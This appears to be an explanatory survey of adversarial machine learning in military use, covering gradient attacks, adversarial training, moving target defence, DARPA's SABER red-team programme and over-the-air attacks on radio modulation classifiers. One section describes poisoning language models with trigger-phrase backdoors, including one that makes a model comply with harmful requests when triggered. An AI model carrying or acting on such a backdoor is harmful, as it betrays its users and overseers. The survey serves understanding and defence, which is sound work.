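# Adversarial machine learning in military communications and defence, and the case for moving target defence

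## What is an attack on a learned model, and what does it mean to defend by moving?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Armed forces use learned models to classify radio signals, recognise targets, detect intruders on their networks and support decisions, and an opponent can gain from a wrong answer in any of these jobs. Most defences harden one model and then leave it in place. In moving target defence, which comes from network security, the defender repeatedly changes parts of the system, usually at random, so that an attacker's knowledge of it becomes less useful.

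### What a classifier learns

Most of the models discussed here are classifiers. A classifier takes a list of numbers, called features (such as the pixel values of an image or successive samples of a radio signal), and returns one label from a fixed set. During training, an algorithm works through many labelled examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the loss. The loss is a measure of error that is high when the model assigns the correct label a low probability. After training, the parameters normally stay fixed while the model labels new inputs.

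Each input to a model is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. Training divides this space into labelled regions, and the surface where two regions meet is a decision boundary. Accuracy on test data measures how often ordinary inputs fall on the correct side of the boundaries, but not how far from the boundaries they fall, and attackers exploit that distance. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that pushes it across a boundary, so that the model gives a wrong answer.

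### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that even a linear model is vulnerable to adversarial examples if its inputs have enough features. Early speculation had blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep neural networks.

A toy model with 1,000 features multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products, and answers "friendly" if the total is above zero and "hostile" if it is below. In this example, every weight is either +1 or −1, and one input scores +4. An attacker shifts every feature by 0.01, downwards where the weight is +1 and upwards where it is −1. Each shift lowers the score by 0.01, so a thousand of them lower it by 10, and the answer flips from "friendly" at +4 to "hostile" at −6. In general, this attack moves the score by ε × m × n, where ε is the size of each shift, m the average size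 of a weight and n the number of features. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of features, even though no single feature changes by more than ε.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on this model, because about half the shifts raise the score and half lower it, leaving a typical net change of around 0.3. A model can therefore be reliable in noisy conditions and still be fooled by a deliberate attack, and training on noise does little to prevent this. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits on randomly perturbed images, the networks still misread 86% to 90% of adversarial examples, against 89% for a network trained without the noise.

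Deep networks are nearly linear over short distances, though not overall. Many use a unit that passes positive values through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) explains that such a network acts as a single linear map, plus a constant, throughout any region where the same units stay active. The toy arithmetic applies inside each region. Linearity may not be the whole explanation, however. Another account holds that models rely on patterns in the data that predict the label well but mean nothing to a human observer.

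### The attacker's problem and the gradient methods

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the attacker's task the form that most later work uses. For an input x with correct label y, and a model with parameters θ and loss L, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

where S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The usual choice is a size limit: no feature may change by more than ε. For colour photographs a common limit is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale that runs from 0 to 255.

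That limit is a proxy for "a person would not notice", which suits images better than much military data. The features of network traffic have to obey the rules of the protocol, and attack methods copied directly from image work tend to produce traffic that could not exist, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025). A radio perturbation has to still work after transmission over the air. In such cases S needs a different definition, but the maximisation stays the same.

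An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is a list of how steeply the loss rises as each feature increases. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses this list once. It looks only at the sign of each entry and shifts every feature by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

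x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

On the toy model this is the best possible attack, because the slope is the same everywhere. In a deep network the slope changes as the input moves, so one large step can miss.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. The attacker computes the gradient, moves the input slightly, and repeats this from the new point for ten or more steps, often starting from a random point within the limit. After each step, the attacker projects the input back within the limit by taking any feature more than ε from its original value and moving it back to exactly ε away. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better, which is why PGD became the usual benchmark for a strong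 attack.

### What an attacker can reach, and how much an attacker knows

FGSM and PGD are evasion attacks, which manipulate a trained model's inputs without changing the model. A poisoning attack corrupts the data a model is trained on or consults. In one well-known version, the attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images and changes their labels to a class the attacker chooses. The trained model then behaves normally except on images with the patch, which it assigns to that class. Moving target defence for learned models mostly defends against evasion. Switching between models does little against poisoning if they were all trained on the same corrupted data.

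Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters and training data. A grey-box attacker knows part of it, perhaps the design or the training data but not the parameters. A black-box attacker has only the model's outputs. White-box attackers may be rare in practice, but NIST says the main reason to study them is that they show how a system performs in the worst case.

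Without the parameters, an attacker cannot compute the gradient directly, but can use a query attack, which submits inputs to the model and uses the outputs to find an input that fools it. If the model returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the score changes. If it returns only labels, the attacker can start from an input that the model already misclassifies and move it step by step towards the original input, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is a small number for an online service with millions of users, but it may be a lot for a receiver that an opponent can reach only by transmitting.

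The other way is to build a surrogate model, an imitation of the target, and prepare the adversarial examples on that. The attacker might train the surrogate on similar data or on answers collected from the target, then run PGD on it with full access and send the target only the finished examples. This relies on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool others. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, examples computed on one digit-reading network made a second network, trained by a different procedure, err on 40.9% of them. One explanation is that models trained for the same task end up with similar decision boundaries. If the attacker already has suitable data, the target may receive no suspicious input before the attack itself.

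An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. Some defences scramble the gradient so that PGD cannot follow it. An attacker who knows this can compute the gradient using a smooth approximation of the scrambling component, and many such defences then fail. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the original evaluations had included attempts at adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and each defence needed an attack tuned to it. A defence that stops a standard attack may therefore still fail against an adaptive one, and this applies to moving defences too.

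### Adversarial training, the standard fixed defence

The defence with the best record is adversarial training. At each step of training, the developer runs an attack against the model as it currently stands, and then updates the parameters on the perturbed inputs with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a minimisation wrapped around the attacker's maximisation:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

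The strength of the inner attack matters a great deal. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) compares networks of the same design trained in several ways on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. It reports accuracy on clean images and robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. AutoAttack, in the last column, is a standard bundle of four attacks.

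| Training | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, ten steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On FGSM examples | 86.1% | 78.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| On ten-step PGD examples | 83.3% | 57.0% | 51.9% | 47.2% |

The middle row shows how robustness figures can mislead. That network looks like the best of the three when tested only with FGSM, but a slightly more patient attacker defeats it completely.

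Adversarial training has held up, unlike most rival defences. Johnson and Rim, writing in August 2026, say it has consistently withstood adaptive evaluation and is the standard against which researchers measure new proposals. Progress has been slow. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2017. The most robust CIFAR-10 model surveyed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack with the 8/255 limit, so it still mislabels about a quarter of the test images under attack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider even this problem, with its small and strictly bounded perturbations, largely unsolved after a decade of work.

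Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on inputs that nobody has attacked. Bunzel's most robust model classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, while the best ordinary model classifies 99.5% correctly. Across 186 adversarially trained models on four benchmarks, the average shortfall against the best ordinary model ranged from 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points. Some of that shortfall comes from older or weaker network designs rather than the training. When Bunzel compared each model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 3.5 to 17.5 points, which is still a large loss for a system that mostly classifies unattacked inputs.

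Training with an inner attack of K steps also takes roughly K times as much computation as usual. Methods that need less computation are approaching the same robustness. The single-step method of Teymourian and colleagues reached 45.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on the network design in the table, compared with 47.2% for ten-step training.

### The intuition for movement

An adversarially trained model is harder to fool, but it is still fixed. *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) bases its argument for movement on this. Given enough time, an attacker can query a fixed model until they learn from its answers how to fool it, and an input that has worked once will keep working. The attacker's surrogate model, estimated gradients and successful examples all remain useful for as long as the target model stays the same.

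Network defenders had already tried to deny attackers this kind of lasting knowledge, for example by shuffling the addresses of machines. *MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) applied the idea to neural networks. It holds several networks trained for the same task and picks one at random to answer each input, so the attacker cannot be sure which network a perturbation has to fool. Amich and colleagues go further and replace the whole set of models after a certain number of queries. Both designs are meant to make the attacker's preparation out of date before it leads to a successful attack.

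Changing the model does not stop an attack that transfers, meaning that an adversarial example made for the old model also fools the new one. The models therefore have to differ in the mistakes they make as well as in their parameters.

Random choice also has a drawback. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows that it helps an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly. Suppose a defence makes a fresh, independent draw each time and classifies a given adversarial example correctly with probability 0.9. The chance that it classifies all twenty submissions correctly is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A defender who drew one model at the start and kept it would have a 90% chance of getting all twenty right.

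## Why do adversaries probe military systems that rely on machine learning?

Armed forces now use learned models for so much of their work that adversaries have good reason to study how those models fail. How much an attacker knows about a model, and how many attempts the attacker gets, depend on where the model is used. An attacker can learn far less from watching a drone than from querying a public website, but may gain far more by fooling the drone.

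### Where armed forces use learned models

Kunertova's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (2026) describes image classifiers that identify vehicles, aircraft and ships in satellite and drone images. The Atlantic Council published the report after a joint study with the office of NATO's chief scientist. Defense Daily's *Army Worked With ‘In-House’ AI Tools At European Exercise* reports that the US Army used software built in-house at Dynamic Front 26, a January 2026 exercise in Europe, to gather and assess information on thousands of simulated threats and targets a day.

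Signals analysis is similar, but uses radio samples instead of pixels. Kunertova wrote in March 2026 that classifiers can separate signals from noise in a crowded spectrum and flag unusual transmissions for a person to examine, though she presents some of this as expectation.

Autonomous vehicles use learned models to interpret the ground ahead. In January 2026 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, confirmed that its RACER programme had finished testing vehicles that cross rough terrain without GPS or a mapped route, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing*. The US Army also uses AI to identify cyber threats, as Collins reported in *5 Latest AI Initiatives at the Army* (2026).

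Decision-support systems combine information from many sources to help commanders decide what to do. The US military has used one, the Maven Smart System, for targeting decisions in the Iran conflict, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*. The Pentagon has also adopted commercial language models through a platform called GenAI.mil, according to ExecutiveGov. Kunertova expects such models to draft routine reports, summarise long documents and play the enemy in war games.

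Opponents will find some of these more attractive than others. Kunertova thinks attacks on models that predict maintenance needs are comparatively unlikely, and concentrates on autonomous weapons and decision support. Each side also has an interest in deceiving the other's systems. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* summarises a study by RAND, a US research institute, which urges the United States to invest in AI tools for deceiving its adversaries' AI-enabled sensors.

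### How an opponent gets to know a model

An attacker gets white-box access by obtaining a copy of the model. A drone that recognises targets without a radio link has to carry the model's parameters on board, and an opponent who recovers the wreck may recover them too. Encrypted storage makes this harder, but more and more equipment carrying such models will be used where it can be lost. Daigle reported in *AI/ML contract for embedded operations signed by SRC, AFRL* (2026) that the defence company SRC won a $24 million US Air Force contract in January 2026 for machine learning that runs on board the platform. The Air Force wants this partly for "attritable" systems, which are cheap enough to lose.

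Stealing the model from its developer gives an adversary the same access without a battle. The experts Kunertova consulted put espionage in suppliers' laboratories among the four most likely actions against military AI. The other three were blinding sensors, spreading misinformation to confuse the algorithms and damaging undersea cables, none of which requires the model's parameters. A stolen copy stays useful as long as other units run the same model. RACER, for example, produced a software package for reuse on many vehicles, so the loss of one vehicle could expose the rest.

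An opponent without a copy of the model can still build a surrogate from materials available to both sides. Anyone can subscribe to a commercial language model and test attacks on it, although the military version may have different settings and safeguards. DARPA notes that several companies have grown out of RACER, so autonomy software may also reach the civilian market. According to Kunertova, developers train vision models on thousands of drone videos of successful strikes, and most military models learn from synthetic data or from earlier conflicts. An opponent who fought in the same war probably has similar footage to train on. These sources provide grey-box knowledge at best, so the attack must transfer from the surrogate to the real model.

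The remaining option is to watch how the system reacts. This is black-box feedback, but it is much less informative than what a web service provides. A web service accepts a file with exact pixel values, returns a label, often with a confidence score, and usually returns the same result if the file is sent again a second later. A drone's camera records a painted panel from a changing distance and angle, in changing light, and the opponent sees only whether the drone turned. The drone may have turned for another reason, such as a second sensor contradicting the camera or a human supervisor stepping in. Each attempt also exposes people and equipment, and may show the defender what the opponent is trying to do.

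As a rough example, suppose a query attack on a drone's model needs 1,000 queries and the opponent manages ten observed passes a day. The attack would take 100 days. If the drone's visible reaction matches the model's actual answer only 80% of the time, the opponent has to repeat each test and take the majority result. Running each test seven times raises the reliability to about 97%, if the errors are independent, but extends the attack to 700 days. An opponent who worked ten times faster would still need 70 days.

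It therefore makes sense for an adversary to do most of the work on a surrogate and use live attempts only to check the result. By the same arithmetic, a defender facing this kind of observation would probably not have to change models often. A new model every month would interrupt even the faster campaign, provided the new model made different mistakes from the old one.

The knowledge these attacks require is also the main reason to doubt that they matter much in practice. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) found that many attacks designed to hide objects from US military AI are infeasible, because the attacker has to know too much and has no practical way to deliver the perturbation. Ordinary deception was often cheaper and more effective. They also recommended combining data from different kinds of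 sensor, which forces an attacker to fool several at once.

This gives moving target defence some support, because it suggests that attackers are held back by a lack of knowledge. But if an opponent would use a decoy anyway, keeping the model unpredictable protects against an attack that few would attempt. Zhang and colleagues' result, however, covers only hidden objects, not false alarms or corrupted training data.

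### Corrupting the data instead

Poisoning requires less knowledge of the model, because the attacker alters the data it will learn from or look up. Military systems are exposed to poisoning to the extent that they use data outsiders can write. Decision-support systems generally work better with more data, so armed forces have a reason to mix their own sensor readings and intelligence with commercial and open sources.

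Homeland Security News Wire reports that an AI system with access to signals intelligence and open-source data led analysts to believe that a Chinese commercial ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran, and the US military nearly boarded it. Nothing in the account suggests deliberate poisoning, but the incident shows what an adversary could hope to achieve with a few well-placed false records.

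The best evidence on how much poisoned data an attacker needs to compromise a language model comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, so larger models, which train on more text, would be harder to poison. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

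The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger is enough to show visibly degraded text, and the poisoned models' perplexity rose by more than 200.

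An attacker who can publish web pages could plausibly place 250 documents, so the result removes one reason to think large models are safe, but it doesn't show that 250 documents could disable a military assistant. ExecutiveGov says the finding applies to a language model "of any size", but the experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters, and many commercial models are much larger. Gibberish is also easy to notice, and the attacker has to get the documents past the developer's filters and later get the trigger in front of the model, which is difficult on a closed network.

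Two further experiments in the same paper tested backdoors that would be more useful to an attacker. In one, a model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The other poisoned the later training stage that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The poisoned model complied with such requests when the trigger was present, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

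Other attackers target the sources a model looks up rather than its training data. ExecutiveGov cites research on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that tries to get chatbots to repeat its propaganda. Follow-up research found that popular chatbots cited websites associated with the network. This is probably the more immediate risk for a staff officer who asks a language model to summarise open-source reporting.

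Poisoning is also hard to time, because the attacker has to act before the developer collects the data, perhaps years before a conflict, and cannot be sure that anyone will train on the poisoned data.

### What happens outside the laboratory

According to the public page of DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown", and nobody has demonstrated attacks on it in operational settings. The programme aims to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack AI systems that the US military could field within one to three years.

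DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), explains why laboratory results may mislead. Most earlier work assumed the attacker had the model's parameters and exact control over its inputs, and did not address how a real opponent would get either. DARPA treats those results as an upper bound on what an attacker could do. It is still unknown whether attacks in the field come close to that bound.

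Laboratory work may also miss some routes of attack. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that "there are more areas of vulnerability than just the model". In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) he adds that the least explored question is how an adversary might combine several kinds of attack. The programme's briefing to bidders, Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, marks eight attacks along the path from the battlefield to the model's answer:

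| Part of the system | What the red team may do there |
|---|---|
| Surroundings | Change the scene so that poisoned data enters training; place a backdoor trigger or an adversarial patch |
| Sensors | Manipulate them directly |
| Link from sensors to storage | Corrupt the data on its way |
| Database | Break in and poison the stored data |
| Model under development | Alter it directly |
| Feed to the deployed model | Degrade it |
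| Deployed model | Probe it to extract information about the model or its training data |

Changing the model from time to time would mainly help against probing and adversarial patches. Most of the other attacks would affect the new model as they did the old one.

SABER consists of two exercises of nine months each. In the first, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a goal. In the second, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise has four experiments, at the end of months one, three, six and nine. The month-one experiment uses only existing tools and sets a baseline for the rest. DARPA scores the red team with the formula

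R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack on a normalised scale, and the three weights θ add up to one. A vehicle that normally averages 20 km/h and manages 15 km/h under attack has a P of 0.75. DARPA wants R to end 40% above its baseline.

If the weights are equal and P, T and C all start at 0.75, the red team can reach that target by cutting time and cost by about 43% each, without slowing the vehicle any further. A higher R may therefore mean that attacks take less time and cost less, not that they do more damage, though either would matter to a commander.

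How much the red team knows will vary. In the call for proposals, DARPA says it will not provide passwords or model parameters in advance, though the team may try to extract parameters from a device by hacking it. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists planned experiments with white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. DARPA uses the last term in answer to a question about "no box" access, so it presumably means that the attacker cannot see even the model's outputs. If DARPA runs comparable attacks at each level of access, it could measure how much less effective they become as the attacker knows less. Anyone arguing for moving target defence badly needs that measurement, because the defence works by reducing what an attacker knows.

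SABER will not test a moving defence. DARPA told bidders that it wanted to assess vulnerabilities, not defences, and that the red team would have no back-and-forth with the team running the vehicles. The programme also covers only models that interpret data, such as classifiers, so its results will not carry over to the language models on GenAI.mil.

Three contracts are public. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract and Lockheed Martin a $4.7 million one in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The plan allows four months of preparation before the first exercise. On that schedule, the first exercise will be under way in December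 2026 whether one counts from February or May, and full results are not due before 2027. Outsiders may see little of them even then, because participants in the exercises need a security clearance and DARPA has to approve anything they publish.

### A new kind of weakness?

Two studies from 2026 differ over how seriously governments should take these attacks. RAND's European arm prepared one of them, *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), for the British Foreign Office and published it in September. It works through five scenarios of attacks on AI in armed forces and critical infrastructure, and much of it concerns what governments believe. If allies and opponents think that British military AI is easy to fool, British defence loses credibility whether or not an attack would succeed.

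The same study warns that governments could miscalculate when an AI system misbehaves. Operators may be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary fault, and even if they recognise an attack, they may not know who was behind it. A government could then blame an opponent for a malfunction, or dismiss a real attack as one. The risk is especially serious where conventional and nuclear forces share command and communications systems, because an attack on the conventional side could accidentally hit the nuclear side.

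RAND also finds that the spread of attack tools empowers non-state groups. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Zhang and colleagues, four years earlier, that many attacks require too much knowledge. Both could be true if the tools have become easy to obtain but knowledge of any particular military model has not.

Kunertova's report is less alarming. She argues that military AI brings no fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, although the consequences grow as forces come to depend on it. The experts at her workshop judged people the most vulnerable part of a military AI system, because opponents can trick them and because they lose skills they no longer practise. Data and algorithms came next, and computing hardware last. In the future she considers most plausible, disciplined cyber security and a resilient power supply keep the risks manageable.

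Like RAND, Kunertova warns that interference is hard to distinguish from system failure, and that speed and opacity could lead to unintended escalation. Both reports recommend fallback systems and clearer thresholds for a response. They differ mainly in emphasis, as RAND wants governments to treat the attacks as a threat to strategic stability as well as a technical problem. Neither report measures how often attacks succeed. Both rely largely on scenarios and expert judgement, so they are better evidence of what a successful attack could lead to than of how likely one is.

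Kunertova's claim that nothing is new in kind holds well for stolen parameters and corrupted databases, which need the same protection as other military secrets. It fits adversarial examples less well, because they exploit a weakness that comes from how the model learned its task. Adversarial training only reduces this weakness, whereas an administrator can usually patch a known software flaw. Good cyber security can keep an opponent from stealing the model, but not from painting a pattern on a tank to fool it.

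Her advice on deterrence is close to the idea behind moving target defence. She recommends that NATO keep its sensitive AI systems opaque to opponents, but warns that this must not weaken accountability inside the alliance. A model that changes at random makes accountability harder, because investigators must rule out one more possible cause after a failure, and they can do so only if the system recorded which model processed each input.

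## How can a radio signal deceive a learned receiver?

An opponent can send chosen inputs to a radio receiver without breaking into it, because the antenna picks up whatever anyone nearby transmits. This makes modulation classifiers, which infer from radio samples how a signal encodes its data, more exposed than most learned models that armed forces use. The radio channel partly protects them, because it distorts the opponent's perturbation on its way to the receiver. Most evidence on how this exposure and protection balance comes from simulation.

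### What the receiver measures

A transmitter sends data by varying a carrier, which is a wave of steady frequency. The receiver compares the incoming wave with two reference waves of that frequency, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. The match with the first gives the in-phase value, I, and the match with the second gives the quadrature value, Q. I and Q determine the wave's amplitude, √(I² + Q²), and its phase, the angle of the point (I, Q). If I is 0.6 and Q is 0.8, the amplitude is 1 and the phase is about 53 degrees.

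Modulation is the rule a transmitter uses to turn bits into changes in the radio wave. Binary phase-shift keying (BPSK) uses two opposite phases, so each symbol carries one bit. QPSK uses four phases, so each symbol carries two bits. 16QAM uses sixteen combinations of amplitude and phase, so each symbol carries four bits. At the same power, however, 16QAM's symbols are closer together, so a smaller disturbance can turn one into another.

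A friendly receiver normally knows the modulation in advance, but an eavesdropper has to work it out. *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (Hameed, György and Gündüz, 2019) describes interception as four steps: tune to the right frequency, detect that a signal is present, extract its features, and demodulate it into bits. Frequency hopping, in which a radio keeps changing its carrier frequency, makes the first step harder, and encryption protects the bits after the last. The eavesdropper identifies the modulation in the third step. One who misidentifies it is unlikely to recover even the encrypted bits, and cannot choose a jamming signal suited to that modulation. Some jammers also start only when they detect a particular modulation. Fooling the modulation classifier does not hide the transmission, so an opponent who has detected it can still jam the whole band with noise.

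Learned classifiers work directly on the I and Q values. A typical one takes 128 successive pairs, or 256 numbers, and returns the name of a modulation. Much of the research uses two public datasets. RML2016.10a has 220,000 synthetic signals in 11 modulations, and RML2018.01A has more than 2.5 million signals of 1,024 pairs each, in 24 modulations. The signals vary in their signal-to-noise ratio. At 10 decibels (dB), the signal has ten times the power of the noise.

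### How large a perturbation is, and who would notice

Engineers usually state the size of a radio perturbation relative to the signal. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Domain Constraints*, give the perturbation-to-signal ratio, in decibels, as

10 · log₁₀(power of the perturbation / power of the signal)

At −10 dB, the perturbation has a tenth of the signal's power. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the perturbation's amplitude is √0.1, or about 32%, of the signal's. At −20 dB, it has 1% of the power and 10% of the amplitude. A power limit restricts the perturbation's total energy, whereas the limit ε on images restricts each feature separately.

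A 32% change would ruin a photograph, but people don't judge by eye whether a radio waveform is genuine, and noise distorts it anyway. In *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019) therefore assessed perturbations by bit error rate, the share of transmitted bits that the intended receiver decodes wrongly, instead of by human perception. The perturbation acts as extra noise at that receiver. To fool an eavesdropper and still deliver its message, a transmitter must keep the errors few enough for its error-correcting code to repair.

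An attacker who wants to confuse someone else's receiver has no message to protect, so the limits are the power of their transmitter and the risk that the receiver detects the interference.

### Where the perturbation enters

Flowers and colleagues grouped attacks by where the perturbation enters the signal. With direct access, the attacker edits the samples just before they reach the classifier. The attacker would have to compromise the eavesdropper's equipment to do this, so the scenario is mainly useful as a worst case. In their simulations on RML2016.10a, a single-step FGSM perturbation at −10 dB pushed a white-box classifier's accuracy below the roughly 9% expected from random guessing among eleven modulations. Random noise needed 8 dB more power, about six times as much, to reduce accuracy as much.

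They also trained three versions of a network on inputs of 128, 256 and 512 samples. Without an attack, the longest input gave the best accuracy. Once the perturbation rose above −15 dB, the order reversed and the shortest input did best. This fits the linear toy model, where an attack gains strength with every added feature. A designer who lengthens the input to cope with noise may also make the classifier easier to fool.

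Some modulations were much harder to disguise than others. In the individual signals that Flowers and colleagues examined, a 16QAM signal changed label at about −30 dB, while a BPSK signal needed about −15 dB, or some thirty times the power. The classifier also mistook the BPSK signal for other modulations that use phase and amplitude, not for one that uses frequency. An attacker who needs a particular wrong label therefore has a harder task than one who will accept any error.

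In the second position, which Flowers and colleagues call "self protect", a transmitter adds the perturbation to its own signal to mislead an eavesdropper. The perturbation stays exactly aligned with the signal, but both now pass through noise and the eavesdropper's receiver. For BPSK, a perturbation at −4 dB brought the eavesdropper's accuracy close to zero with no noticeable effect on the bit error rate, as long as the signal-to-noise ratio was above 15 dB. In noisier conditions, with a perturbation at −8 dB, the transmitter needed about 2 dB, or almost 60%, more power to keep its original error rate. An eavesdropper at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB still classified that signal correctly 20% of the time. For 16QAM, a perturbation at −4 dB corrupted about 16% of the bits even without noise, so in many cases it would have hurt the intended receiver more than the eavesdropper.

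Small timing and tuning errors weakened the attack. An eavesdropper does not know exactly when a transmission begins, so it cuts the signal into blocks at slightly different points from the ones the attacker assumed. With a perturbation at −12 dB, a shift of four samples, or half a symbol, raised the classifier's accuracy by 20%. A tuning error of only 0.1% of the sampling rate raised it by about 10%. Flowers and colleagues suggest that a receiver could use this by classifying several shifted versions of each signal and comparing the answers, although each extra pass takes computing time that a small device may not have.

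The third position is "cover", in which a separate device sends the perturbation. One well-equipped transmitter could protect several cheap ones, or an attacker could disturb a receiver that is picking up someone else's signal. The perturbation has to work at any delay, because the device cannot align it with a signal it does not control. Flowers and colleagues defined this attack but did not test it.

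### What the channel does to a perturbation

A perturbation from a separate device also travels over its own path. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels*, simulated this case on RML2016.10a. In their model the receiver gets

r = H₁x + H₂δ + n

where x is the transmitter's signal, δ the perturbation and n noise. H₁ and H₂ describe what the two paths do to what travels along them. The attacker's path, H₂, weakens the perturbation with distance (path loss) and behind obstacles (shadowing). It also causes fading, where copies of a wave arrive by different routes and partly reinforce or cancel one another. All this changes the amplitude and phase of each sample, so the pattern that arrives is no longer the one the attacker computed.

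Earlier attacks had ignored H₂. When Kim and colleagues sent a perturbation designed this way through the simulated channel, it had almost no effect at low power.

An attacker who knows the channel can compensate for it. The obvious method is to divide each sample of the perturbation by the channel's gain so that the intended pattern arrives intact, but this works badly because it uses most of the power where the channel is weakest. If one sample passes at full strength and another at a tenth of its amplitude, the attacker has to send the second at ten times the amplitude, and so a hundred times the power, to deliver both equally. That leaves about 1% of the power for the first. Kim and colleagues instead put more power where the channel was strong and corrected only the phase. The pattern arrived distorted but much stronger, and the classifier made more errors.

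The next experiments gave the attacker less information. In one, the attacker did not know the signal at the receiver and used a universal perturbation, a single pattern meant to work on many signals. It was computed from 40 signals collected beforehand. When the attacker knew the exact channel, this attack beat the other limited-information attacks, so knowing the channel mattered more than knowing the signal. When the attacker knew only the channel's statistics, a universal perturbation computed on a surrogate, a separately trained model with the same structure as the target, did about as well as one computed on the target itself.

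These results suggest that a receiver may gain more from hiding its location and its channel than from hiding its parameters. A receiver that only listens has an advantage here, because an opponent normally estimates a channel from signals sent through it.

### A test with real radios

*Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (Sandler, Relich and colleagues, 2022) tested such perturbations on hardware with US Navy funding. The tests used two software-defined radios, which process signals largely in software, at distances of 4 to 16 feet (1.2 to 4.9 metres). The signals occupied 10 MHz of bandwidth around 5 GHz.

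PGD takes many steps for each input, which made it too slow for a modern radio that may handle ten million samples a second. Sandler and colleagues computed universal perturbations in advance, as well as a separate one for each modulation. The modulation is known at the transmitter, so the transmitter only has to load the matching perturbation and add it to the signal. The perturbations had to work at any phase, because a signal's phase changes on its way to the receiver.

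The attack still worked when transmitted by radio. The classifier's accuracy on attacked signals fell by a further 3.7% between the simulation and the radio test at 4 feet, and its accuracy on clean signals fell by 5.4%, probably because it had trained only on simulated data. Between 4 and 16 feet the received signal weakened by 11.8 dB, but accuracy changed by less than 1% on either kind of signal. Random noise of the same strength and a shuffled copy of the perturbation did not substantially reduce accuracy, so the attack's effect came from the perturbation's pattern, not its added power. At −14 dB, or 4% of the signal's power, the perturbation raised the bit error rate by less than 1% compared with equally strong noise.

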